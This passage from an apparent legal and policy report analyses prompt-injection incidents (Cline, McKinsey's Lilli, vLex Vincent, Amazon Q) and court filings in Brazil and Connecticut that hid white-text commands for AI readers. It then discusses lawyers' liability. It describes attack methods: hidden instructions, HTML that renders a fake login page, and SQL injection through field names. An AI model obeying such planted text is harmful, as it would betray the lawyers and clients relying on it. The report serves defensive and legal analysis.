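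Cline had deleted the wrong token. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the one that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. The new version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. A monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

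The Hacker News (2026), citing StepSecurity, reported roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline saw no malicious behaviour, so the known harm was that an AI agent was installed on computers whose owners had not asked for it. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

Cline's public advisory, which OSV reproduces as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to "a compromised npm publish token". It explains how to remove OpenClaw but does not mention the triage agent, Khan's warnings or the failed revocation. Its severity is rated "low", and its weakness-type field is empty. Other accounts focus on the agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, stressed that Cline had given broad tools to an agent that anyone could reach through an issue title. The AI Incident Database names prompt injection and cache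 poisoning, and lists Anthropic as an alleged developer of the system and Cline as a deployer and a victim.

The triage agent probably led to the theft of the token, but this has not been proved. The security company Snyk, in *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had published. Khan says only that the agent is the most obvious route. The difference matters less for prevention, because Khan's tests had already shown that the route could be exploited.

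Cline's repairs went beyond the token. It removed the triage agent, stopped using the shared cache in publishing jobs, and moved npm publishing to a system that ties each release to an automated GitHub job. StepSecurity found that version 2.3.0 lacked the cryptographic record that linked legitimate Cline releases to their source code. An installer that required this record would have blocked version 2.3.0.

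### Lilli: access to the prompts behind a consultancy's advice

McKinsey, the consulting firm, built an assistant called Lilli for its own staff, so McKinsey is both the vendor and the deploying firm. Consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, directed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli. CodeWall describes the attack in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

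The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those wrote users' search queries to a database. McKinsey's programmers had used parameterised queries to protect the search terms against SQL injection, but the software copied the data field names into its database commands without that protection. The agent gained access to the database by putting commands in the field names and reading the error messages.

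CodeWall and McKinsey agree that the vulnerability was real. CodeWall reported it to McKinsey on 1 March, and says McKinsey closed all the open endpoints the next day and took its development environment offline. The extent of the access is less certain. CodeWall claimed that within two hours it had full read and write access to the production database, where it counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also reported finding 95 configurations of system prompts and model settings, and said the prompts were in the database it could alter.

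CodeWall argued that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's prompts with a single command, and so slanted the financial models or risk assessments of consultants across the firm. It did not report changing any prompts itself, so the part of the case closest to poisoned advice remained a possibility. CodeWall also found 3.68 million fragments of the research documents that Lilli searches. It described these as readable, but its account does not show that an attacker could have changed them, which retrieval poisoning would require.

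McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March that it had fixed the issue within hours. It said its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk", although CodeWall had obtained a list of their names.

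There are good reasons to doubt CodeWall's larger claims. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, accepts that the vulnerability was credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of what it retrieved. CodeWall's post also doesn't clearly distinguish what the agent could have reached from what it opened or took. CodeWall has a product to sell, and its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to dispute the claim about write access, though readers cannot tell what it changed.

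Most outsiders blamed ordinary failures of software security. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack the same, but added that writable system prompts create a risk that traditional security frameworks have no category for. Kiledjian similarly recommends versioning and monitoring prompts. He rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because that depends on what the database records.

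McKinsey's statement addresses access to client data but not whether anyone had altered Lilli's instructions or answers. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, so any tampering could have affected a great deal of advice. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) suggests that after such an incident a firm should ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether earlier outputs need checking again. McKinsey could answer the first question by comparing the prompts with earlier copies, if it kept them. Checking earlier outputs would be expensive, because consultants would have to identify the work that relied on Lilli and redo some of it.

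### Vincent: a false login page from a hidden quotation

Vincent is a legal research assistant made by vLex, which the legal software firm Clio bought for $1 billion in late 2025. According to the law firm Jones Walker, more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use the platform. In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor published *CaseBreak*, which demonstrated that a document could make Vincent act against the lawyer using it.

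PromptArmor hid a fake witness quotation at the bottom of a document, in white text on a white background. The quotation contained HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. When a user asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, it included the fake one. The browser treated the code as part of Vincent's page and covered the screen with a copy of the vLex login form, loaded from the attacker's website. Anything the user typed there went to the attacker's server.

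Training the model to ignore planted instructions might not have prevented this. The hidden passage contained no instructions for Vincent, which did what the user had asked. The unsafe step came afterwards, when vLex's software let the browser run code that should have appeared as plain text. Web developers have long known how to prevent that. Input screening could also have caught the white text, and Jones Walker blames the lack of it.

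PromptArmor demonstrated the false login page and showed the captured credentials in its server logs. It also noted that Vincent's answers could run scripts, and that a saved chat could run them again each time someone opened it. It inferred from this that an attacker could have stolen client data or taken over a user's session, but it did not report doing either. PromptArmor's original headline used the term "remote code execution", which suggests control of the user's computer. PromptArmor later retitled the disclosure and described the narrower problem of scripts running in the user's browser.

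vLex fixed the flaws before publication, and PromptArmor praised its speed. PromptArmor also advised law firms to restrict access to collections that contain untrusted documents, and to forbid staff to upload documents from unverified sources on the internet. The first precaution is cheap. The second suits some legal research, but the buyer's lawyers in the data room could not follow any similar rule for the seller's documents, because reading them is the job.

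PromptArmor reported no actual victims. The attack threatened the lawyer's credentials more directly than the legal advice, although someone with those credentials might have gained access to a client's files.

### Whether companies blame what already has an owner

The table compares the causes and repairs. It includes a separate group of flaws in Amazon Q, which researchers exploited through prompt injection in 2025. The third column is inferred from the cause, since the companies rarely named a responsible team.

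| Case | Cause named | Owner implied | Repair made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, planted prompt | AWS: a token with too much permission | AWS staff who run builds and manage credentials | New token, clean release, memory protection; later, stricter filters |
| Amazon Q, injection flaws | AWS: commands that could run without confirmation | AWS's product team, then the programmer who confirms | Requests for the user's approval |
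| Cline | Cline's advisory: a compromised publishing token | Cline's release staff | Agent and shared cache removed, token revoked, new publishing system |
| Lilli | McKinsey: "a vulnerability" in the tool | McKinsey's software security staff | Open endpoints closed, public documentation blocked |
| Vincent | PromptArmor: hidden text and unsafe display of the answer | vLex's developers; law firms for uploads | Changes in line with PromptArmor's advice |

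If companies prefer to blame causes that someone is already responsible for, we would expect them to name a credential or a database flaw even when the agent's design was also necessary for the incident. The notices on Amazon Q and Cline fit this prediction. Cline's advisory mentions only the token used to publish the release, but Cline's triage agent probably also counts as a cause under the test that Porter and colleagues suggest. The intruder needed a live token and probably obtained it through that agent, which ran commands for strangers.

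Cline may have had an innocent reason for saying less in the advisory, however. People read a security advisory to find out which version to remove, and they don't need to know how an intruder obtained a token to do that. Cline was more open with Khan, saying that the workflow's design needed hardening and that any future triage agent would have stricter limits on its privileges. It also removed the existing agent. Someone who read only the advisory would therefore underestimate how much Cline had accepted and fixed.

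Lilli and Vincent are weaker tests because conventional flaws explain most of what happened, so a company that blamed those flaws would mostly have been right. CodeWall's agent could have broken into the same database even if Lilli had contained no AI.

AWS offers a better comparison, because the same company handled two kinds of flaw in the same product. It gave the token problem a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, within days of the first news report. In the other case, Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* showed that a planted instruction could make the assistant run commands on a programmer's computer, and noted that AWS had patched this without issuing a CVE. AWS described the repairs in October 2025, in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*. It emphasised that the attacks needed an open chat and intentional access to a malicious file. It had made the tool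 ask for confirmation before running certain commands, and it referred customers to its shared responsibility models, the published tables that divide security tasks between AWS and its users. (Vendors differ on whether to treat injection as a flaw at all, and their policies affect who bears the loss.)

By 2026 AWS had begun to name some design faults. In March it assigned a CVE for "improper trust boundary enforcement" in its Kiro coding tool, in *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), and in June it used the same phrase for Amazon Q, in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). The Amazon Q flaw allowed commands in a project's configuration files to run automatically after a programmer opened the project and agreed to trust it. The attack apparently did not require manipulating the model, so the label may still not cover the harder problem of an agent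 that reads hostile text and obeys it. The fix again relied on the user, who, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*, must now explicitly approve the kind of connected program used in the attack before the plugin starts it.

Requiring approval makes the programmer responsible for the last check. This helps when the programmer can judge the command, but much less when requests are frequent or obscure. AWS's earlier fix required approval for commands such as "find" and "grep", which programmers use constantly to search files. Someone who sees dozens of harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one out of habit.

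The evidence therefore only partly supports the suspicion. Two companies led their public notices with a credential, and AWS was quicker to catalogue a credential problem than an injection problem. But these few cases became public because someone found them interesting, and nobody has checked what companies blamed in a larger set of incidents against an independent judgement of the causes. The pattern is also weak evidence of motive. A company may name the token because it can replace a token the same day, while deciding what an agent should be allowed to do takes months.

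### Why a company's own account is not enough

Two companies gave assurances that they later had to correct. AWS first described the Amazon Q incident as a "potentially unapproved code modification" that someone had "attempted". Two days later, it acknowledged in its notice that it had shipped the malicious code with the extension. Cline's assurance about its tokens was wrong for six days, and Khan learned this only after someone had used the token that still worked. Neither correction shows dishonesty, since early investigations are often mistaken. But AWS issued its first notice only after 404 Media had published the story, and Kevin McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if the intruder had wanted to test whether Amazon would own up, AWS had failed.

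The company also tends to hold the evidence. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing pull requests and other public traces of the attack. On his blog, mbgsec (2025), Bargury described reconstructing part of the intruder's activity from an independent archive of GitHub events. He had read one of the intruder's repositories the day before it disappeared along with the account. Deleting hostile code can be sensible, because others might copy it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking when the intruder obtained the token. Bargury publicly asked AWS for the missing pull requests.

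Outside researchers have their own interests. CodeWall, PromptArmor and Wiz all sell security products or services, and a more frightening account is better advertising. Khan disclosed a personal connection to the incident: the intruder may have used Khan's own tool. Their reports are still valuable because they usually describe the attack in enough detail for others to test it. By that standard, CodeWall's report is the weakest and Khan's is the strongest, because Khan's includes the faulty configuration, a test log and Cline's replies.

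Public databases depend on these same accounts and can introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes machine-written summaries of AI incidents. According to its *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), "safeguards prevented actual damage", but AWS had credited a syntax error, which is not a safeguard. *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) states that "no client data was compromised", but McKinsey had said only that it found no evidence of access.

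The AI Incident Database's entry on Lilli, *Incident 1412*, is worded more carefully, but the only report it lists is CodeWall's own post. The entry's automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause, although nearly everyone who examined the flaw blamed the database query. A count of causes across such records would mix the judgements of companies, rivals and classification software, with no easy way to separate them.

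### No identified client

None of these notices, disclosures, news stories or database entries identifies a client who lost money by relying on poisoned advice. CodeWall's report describes a way to corrupt advice across a whole firm, but the AI Incident Database lists only McKinsey, its staff and Lilli's users as harmed parties in that case, and no clients.

This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. The unauthorised Cline release was easy to detect because it lacked a record that earlier releases had, and a monitoring system flagged it within minutes. A summary that leaves out one lawsuit has no comparable sign of tampering. In the data-room case, the client would first learn that its lawyers had missed a claim, and the firm would probably suspect an ordinary oversight by the partner who signed the memo. Unless someone went back to the distribution agreement and looked for white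 text, the loss would be recorded as the result of a negligent review. If the firm then settled privately, there might be no public record of the loss.

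## Court filings: hidden instructions and the lawyer's duty to check

Someone has to sign a court filing, so a judge who finds hidden text in one usually knows whom to question. In 2026, judges in Brazil and Connecticut punished the people who had planted such text. Neither judge had to decide what should happen to a lawyer when an opponent's hidden text corrupts the lawyer's own work. The closest guidance comes from the rules of professional conduct and sanctions for invented citations.

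### Barros v. Lima: a command for the other side's AI

*Elisandro Martins de Barros v. Renato Ribeiro de Lima* was an ordinary employment claim in the labour court of Parauapebas, in northern Brazil. The claimant wanted about R$842,500 in severance pay, overtime and other sums. The defendant never responded, and on 12 May 2026 the court granted part of the claim.

The claimant's petition contained a sentence, in white type on a white background, instructing any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. Sagin reproduces the sentence from the judgment in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar.

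The hidden instruction's wording fits a defence lawyer's AI tool better than the court's, which several American commentators describe as the target, because contesting a petition and challenging its documents are the defendant's job. According to the translation in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the judge found that the lawyers wanted any AI used by the opposing party or the court to produce "a superficial response or a biased draft judgment". If the defendant had hired a lawyer who drafted with AI, the instruction might have corrupted that lawyer's work.

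The court used Galileu, a generative AI system that a regional labour court developed and Brazil's labour courts then adopted nationally. Brazil's National Justice Council (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the courts, reports in *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026) that Galileu flagged the hidden command and blocked the suspicious content, and that the judge also checked it. Sagin instead credits the judge, who noticed oddities in the petition and changed the colour of the type. The accounts are compatible if the judge was following up Galileu's alert. One success doesn't show how many hidden commands Galileu misses, and Sagin doubts that Brazilian court systems in general filter them out.

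Brazil's code of civil procedure allows fines of up to 20% of a claim's value for serious abuse of the courts, but it normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar. The judge reasoned that this protection exists so that lawyers can defend clients independently, and that a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage" loses it. The client was not to blame, because only lawyers may draft a petition and the client had no access to the drafting.

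The command had no effect, but the judge held that the lawyers committed the wrong when they filed the document, whether or not any AI obeyed the command. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250 (US$16,000), and reported them to the state bar.

Sagin quotes the judge as saying that the content of a signed petition is the lawyer's entire and exclusive responsibility. Read literally, that would also cover a defence lawyer who signed a weak response because of the planted sentence. But the judge was writing about lawyers who had planted the text themselves, and had no reason to consider a lawyer who had been deceived.

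### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group: a command that no AI read

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. After losing a similar motion, Elliott filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026. The new motion contained tiny white text with instructions for any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse the earlier denial.

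Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. found the text on a printed copy and ordered Elliott to explain it. Elliott kept hiding messages in later filings, but these were jokes and a video link rather than commands. According to Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, one of them arrived on the morning of the hearing.

Elliott told the court that the original text was an "audit" to find out whether anyone really read the filings. The judge did not find this explanation credible. In an email quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), Elliott argued that either the court used no AI and the text did nothing, or an AI read the text and the audit succeeded. This argument leaves out the result that matters, in which an AI obeys the text and a clerk or opposing lawyer relies on its answer. Elliott could have run the test harmlessly by asking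 the AI to include an unusual word.

The court did not use AI to review filings, so the command did not affect any ruling. Judge Spader held, as the Brazilian judge had, that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. He also described the text as aimed at any reader's AI, which would include the opposing lawyer's.

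The rule on generative AI that Connecticut had adopted in June dealt with errors in the tools' output, so the judge relied on the court's inherent authority, the duty of candour, and the good faith that anyone filing a document already had to certify. He cited *Barros* only as an illustration, after using Google's Gemini to translate it.

The judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required paper filings delivered in person. He imposed no fine, and the case continued. Berman reports that the judge considered this restriction the narrowest measure that would reliably work. It is also a crude form of input screening, because a scanner cannot pick up white type from a printed page.

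### Sanctions since then

Brazilian courts have since found more hidden commands. PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports fines of R$32,800 against a lawyer in the state of Paraíba. An appeal judge refused to suspend the fines, according to the same outlet's *Caso inédito* (2026). In Rondônia, the state bar suspended a lawyer under investigation before the court's formal notice arrived, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

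The first known case at Brazil's Supreme Court led to a much smaller penalty. In *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, Macia (2026) reports that the court's technology staff found two identical hidden passages in a petition, totalling more than 400 words. The lawyer admitted hiding them, accepted personal responsibility and said the client had not known. Two justices voted in September to fine the lawyer R$3,242. In *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, Maia (2026) reported on 1 October that one of the two, Alexandre de Moraes, had fined another lawyer R$5,000.

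These decisions put responsibility on the person who planted the text and spare clients who knew nothing about it. They would be little help in the data-room case, because nobody filed the distribution agreement in court, so no judge had authority over it, and the person who added the white text may not be a lawyer. Bush and Gray note that other laws, such as those on fraud, could still apply to that person. The buyer's lawyers, by contrast, are easy to identify and already have professional duties.

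### Competence and supervision when the lawyer is the target

Lawyers must follow the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct in the form their state has adopted. Rule 1.1 requires the skill, thoroughness and preparation "reasonably necessary" for the work. Under an official comment to the rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* 202505 takes this to mean understanding a tool well enough to use it consistently with a lawyer's other duties.

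A lawyer who reviews an opponent's documents with AI should therefore know that they may contain hidden instructions for the AI. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, written after *Elliott*, the law firm Holland & Hart advised litigators to check the other side's filings and evidence for invisible text. A disciplinary body could use such advice as evidence of what careful lawyers do, although it doesn't set the legal standard.

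Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on supervision, require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that its lawyers and non-lawyer helpers meet professional standards. An individual supervisor is responsible for someone else's breach only if the supervisor ordered or knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act.

Rule 5.3 was written for human helpers and does not fit AI agents well. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem by treating supervision of "technological agents" as part of competence. It requires lawyers to understand how a tool retrieves documents and how it commonly fails, and to supervise it more closely as it becomes more autonomous. The guidance doesn't mention injected content, but these requirements are broad enough to cover it.

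In the data-room case, a disciplinary body would ask whether the partner reviewed the manufacturer's disputes thoroughly enough. It would separately ask whether the firm's managers had provided training, screening and a policy for documents from the other side. The managers could be in breach even if the partner had followed the firm's policy.

ABA Formal Opinion 512, the association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, makes the partner's position harder to judge. It says that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it. Mississippi's bar copied this passage, and a National Law Review article quotes and criticises it. Relying on experience is sensible for ordinary errors, but experience with ordinary documents reveals little about how a tool handles one with hidden instructions. A firm could use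 an agent on 200 honest sellers' data rooms without trouble and still be deceived by a seller who plants instructions in the next one.

In the opinion's own example, which resembles the data room, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate. Suppose the partner instead compares a random tenth of the documents in the current data room with the agent's work. If only one document records the distributor's claim, there is a 90% chance that the sample leaves it out. The sample might include the doctored distribution agreement, but the agent may have summarised that agreement correctly, because the planted text changed what the agent reported about papers in another folder.

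### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies to the court that its factual claims have evidentiary support and its legal arguments have a proper basis. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but doesn't guarantee that the filing is correct. If the court finds a violation, it will normally hold the law firm jointly responsible as well.

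Connecticut's June 2026 rule, Section 4-9 of its Practice Book, is more specific. As quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, it requires anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing to independently verify the output. The rule mentions faulty citations, fabricated quotations, and inaccurate or fabricated evidence. Anyone who files a document also represents that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to meet existing obligations, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, and a serious breach can end the case.

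Section 4-9 doesn't make an exception for errors that an opponent caused. If injected content led a lawyer's tool to invent a quotation, the lawyer would still have failed to verify it. An omission is harder to fit under the rule, because the rule's examples all concern false material in a filing. But they are only examples, and a court could find that a statement of facts with a large gap was inaccurate.

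A lawyer's responsibility can also depend on what the lawyer knows. Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to tell the court about binding legal authority against their client that the other side has missed, but only if they know of it. A lawyer whose corrupted research tool hid such a case would not break that rule, but might still have researched the law incompetently.

None of these filing rules applies to the data-room memo, because it went to a client. The partner who signed it made no promise to a court. Rule 1.1 still applies, as does any duty to the client under contract or negligence law.

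### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have much more experience with invented citations than with hidden instructions. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge found bad faith, although *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) describes the conduct as negligent reliance on AI. The finding rested largely on the fact that the lawyers kept defending the cases after the court had questioned them. A lawyer who discovers an injection after filing should therefore correct the record at once, however innocent the original mistake.

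On 9 June 2026, Connecticut's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in *Tov Realty v. Suarez* over fabricated citations. The case began when a landlord tried to evict a tenant who had objected to a rent increase. GovTech reports that a brief prepared with the help of Yale law students exposed the problem. One quotation in the landlord's filing, for example, did not appear in the case it cited.

Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor* describes another case involving the same law firm. The firm's lawyer said the research came from Lexis, a conventional legal database, and that ChatGPT had only organised and formatted the brief and kept it within the word limit. The filed version still contained wrong citations and quotations, which the lawyer reported to the court after reading a brief from outside groups. If the lawyer's account is right, someone needed to check the brief after ChatGPT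 edited it, because checking the research beforehand would not have been enough.

On 23 June 2026, a New York appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 in sanctions and the lawyer's firm to pay $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

These cases are a close precedent for an injection that produces a false citation. Why the tool invented the case matters little, because the lawyer could have looked it up and didn't. Judge Spader contrasted Elliott's deliberate conduct with the carelessness in *Tov Realty*, and a lawyer deceived by an opponent would be careless at most. The precedent is weaker when an injection makes the tool leave something out, because there is no citation to look up.

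### Checking outputs and guarding inputs

Judge Spader explained that Connecticut's AI rule applies to AI output, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. A duty to verify output does not cover a person who plants a command in a document for others to read. Spader gave this as the reason he needed another legal basis for the sanction.

The judge in Elliott's case wrote that lawyers need to "know and to review what they feed into these systems" as well as what they get back, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. He warned that an opponent's evidence, a witness statement or an expert report could contain hidden text. These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, so they don't bind other courts, but they are the clearest judicial statement so far that lawyers should check what they give an AI system.

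Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, go further and advise firms to check documents as they come in. They argue that most AI policies cover only the AI's answers, though they offer no survey to support this. They also recommend ranking tools by what they can do with their output, citing the false login page in Vincent.

The data-room case shows why checking the output is not enough. Suppose the memo describes 12 disputes, citing a document for each, and the partner opens all 12 documents and finds that every date, sum and quotation is right. The memo still omits a thirteenth dispute, the distributor's claim, and contains nothing that would lead the partner to it.

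Someone could catch the omission by checking in the other direction, listing the disputes in the data room's litigation folder and looking for each one in the memo. This doesn't require anyone to suspect an injection, and it would also catch an ordinary omission by the agent. But that person would have to make the list without the same agent, which might leave the claim out again.

Screening the input could also have caught this attack. Sagin suggests copying a document's entire text into a plain editor, where white type becomes visible, and estimates that this takes five seconds. Software would have to do it for thousands of files. Bush and Gray caution that hidden text can be innocent, since scanned documents often have an invisible text layer, so a person has to review what the software flags.

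Brazil's National Justice Council gives the most detailed official guidance on combining the two kinds of check. It considers output filters necessary but insufficient, because they work best when the forbidden content can be defined in advance. It therefore recommends that court systems record the size, colour and position of text and keep suspicious passages away from the model. It also recommends preserving those passages as evidence and noting the discovery in the case file.

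It also recommends fixed formats for answers, with a source for each point. This could help reveal omissions if the format follows the way the documents are organized. For example, a due diligence tool could have to report on every folder, including those in which it found no claims. The partner would then see "none found" beside the litigation folder and might open it.

### Whether a deceived signer should answer

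California's guidance states that a lawyer "remains fully responsible for any outputs and work product" made with AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* attributes the same position to ABA Formal Opinion 512. Judge Spader likewise wrote that the promise of AI depends on a human being who "remains responsible for the result".

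There are good reasons to hold the lawyer responsible even when hidden instructions corrupted the tool's work. The client and the court see only the signed work and cannot inspect the tool. The lawyer chose to use it and could have read the documents instead. Excusing lawyers whenever this happens would also reward those who kept no records, since they could blame an injection that nobody could rule out.

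The opposing view is that a lawyer should not be punished for missing something that no reasonable check would have revealed. The wording of Rule 1.1, the supervision rules and Rule 11 supports this view, because they all use a standard of reasonableness. The National Justice Council also warns that, in practice, human review can become a mere formality, especially when there are many cases, unless reviewers have logs, sources and warnings about suspicious passages. The council was writing about courts, but a partner whose vendor provides none of these has the same problem.

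The two positions conflict less than they appear to. "Fully responsible" can mean that lawyers may not hand their duties to a machine, without meaning that every error is misconduct. A disciplinary body would still have to decide which checks were reasonable. Neither California nor Alabama has used wording clear enough to support the stricter reading, that whoever signs a filing is at fault however convincing the deception was.

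The excuse would probably fail in the data-room case even on the more generous view. Ordinary software could have revealed the white text. More importantly, the distributor's claim was in readable papers the firm had been hired to review, so the partner could have found it without knowing anything about prompt injection.

A forged letter stating that the distributor had settled would be a harder case. A human reader might believe it as readily as an agent would, so the use of AI would hardly matter. The firm's responsibility would depend on whether a careful lawyer would have confirmed the settlement independently.

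No published decision or bar opinion from 2026 appears to settle whether an undetectable injection excuses the signer. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) raises the related question of whether competence and diligence require a lawyer to find misstatements in an opponent's court filing. The proposal concerns AI errors that the opponent failed to correct, but such a duty would also make it harder for lawyers to say that they had trusted the other side's document.

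Auditors have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. An auditor signs an opinion on accounts prepared by the client's managers, who may have reason to deceive. International Standard on Auditing 240 requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, including one caused by fraud. Under the standard, a properly conducted audit can still miss a skilful forgery, but an auditor who has reason to doubt a document must investigate.

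Auditors also trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to find false entries, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to find missing ones. California's guidance warns lawyers that AI outputs may be incomplete but doesn't prescribe a test for omissions. Auditors must also document their work, so an auditor deceived by a client can show which checks they did. The partner in the data-room case would need a similar record to argue that the review had been reasonable.

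## Negligence, agency and product liability: who must pay the client

In the data-room case, professional discipline could end the partner's career, but it would not normally return the client's $2 million. To recover the money, the client needs a civil claim against someone who can pay. It could sue the law firm that wrote the memo, the seller, or the companies behind the software. Its chances against each differ a good deal, mainly because it lost only money. This section starts from American law, which varies between states.

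### The claim against the law firm

To win a negligence claim, the client must prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm breached that duty, and that the breach caused it a loss. The duty is easy to prove because lawyers owe one to their clients. Their contract usually includes a promise of reasonable skill, so the client can often sue for breach of contract too. Lawyers call either claim malpractice.

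The client could argue that the firm breached its duty in two ways. The firm did not screen the seller's documents for hidden text, and nobody compared the memo with the litigation folder. Courts usually judge professionals by what competent members of the profession do, and other lawyers testify about that practice. If few firms screened for hidden text at the time, that failure is easier to defend. The failure to check the folder is harder to defend, because lawyers read litigation files in due diligence long before they had AI.

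Following common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeal court held tug owners liable for two barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts apply this reasoning less readily to lawyers and doctors, so the client would do better to start with the argument about the unread folder.

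### What screening is worth under the Hand formula

Hand later proposed a test of how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent to leave out a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

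B < P × L

Many precautions only reduce a risk, so their cost has to be compared with the reduction. To use invented figures, suppose each deal carries a 0.5% chance that an injection will cost the client $2 million, and that input screening costs $1,500 per deal and removes 80% of the risk.

Expected loss without screening = 0.005 × $2,000,000 = $10,000

Reduction from screening = 0.80 × $10,000 = $8,000

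Cost of screening = $1,500

A firm that skipped screening would save $1,500 but expose its client to a further $8,000 of expected loss, which is negligent under this test. Screening still leaves $2,000 of expected loss. If the client suffered a loss despite the screening, and the firm had taken every other reasonable precaution, the client would have no negligence claim.

The result depends heavily on the probability of a loss, which nobody has measured for data rooms. Screening breaks even at a probability of $1,500 ÷ (0.80 × $2,000,000), or 0.094%, which is about one deal in 1,070. Zhang and colleagues' count of CVs implied that about 0.07% contained hidden instructions. If 0.07% of deals ended in a $2 million loss, screening would be worth only $1,120 and a firm could reasonably skip it. But CVs are a poor guide to data rooms. A data room holds thousands of documents and its seller may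 have millions at stake, which raises the probability, but many planted instructions would fail or do no harm. Each side's expert could therefore choose an estimate that favors that side.

A court should judge a second precaution by what it adds to the first. Suppose a junior lawyer could list every dispute in the litigation folder without using AI, at a cost of $3,000, and would catch 90% of the omissions that screening had not prevented. If injection still causes $2,000 of expected loss after screening, the list is worth 0.90 × $2,000 = $1,800 against injection alone, which is less than it costs. But the list would also catch claims that the agent leaves out through ordinary error. If those omissions add $4,000 of expected loss, the list is worth 0.90 × ($2,000 + $4,000) = $5,400, and the firm should make it. A firm that budgets for injection separately could decide against the list, even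 though it would have prevented this client's loss.

Juries usually hear about "reasonable care" rather than a formula, and reliable figures to put into one are rare. The formula still helps explain why a court would be unsympathetic to a firm that knew about a cheap, effective safeguard and omitted it. The vendor could fail the same test, but that would not excuse the firm.

### Whether the attacker's act breaks the chain

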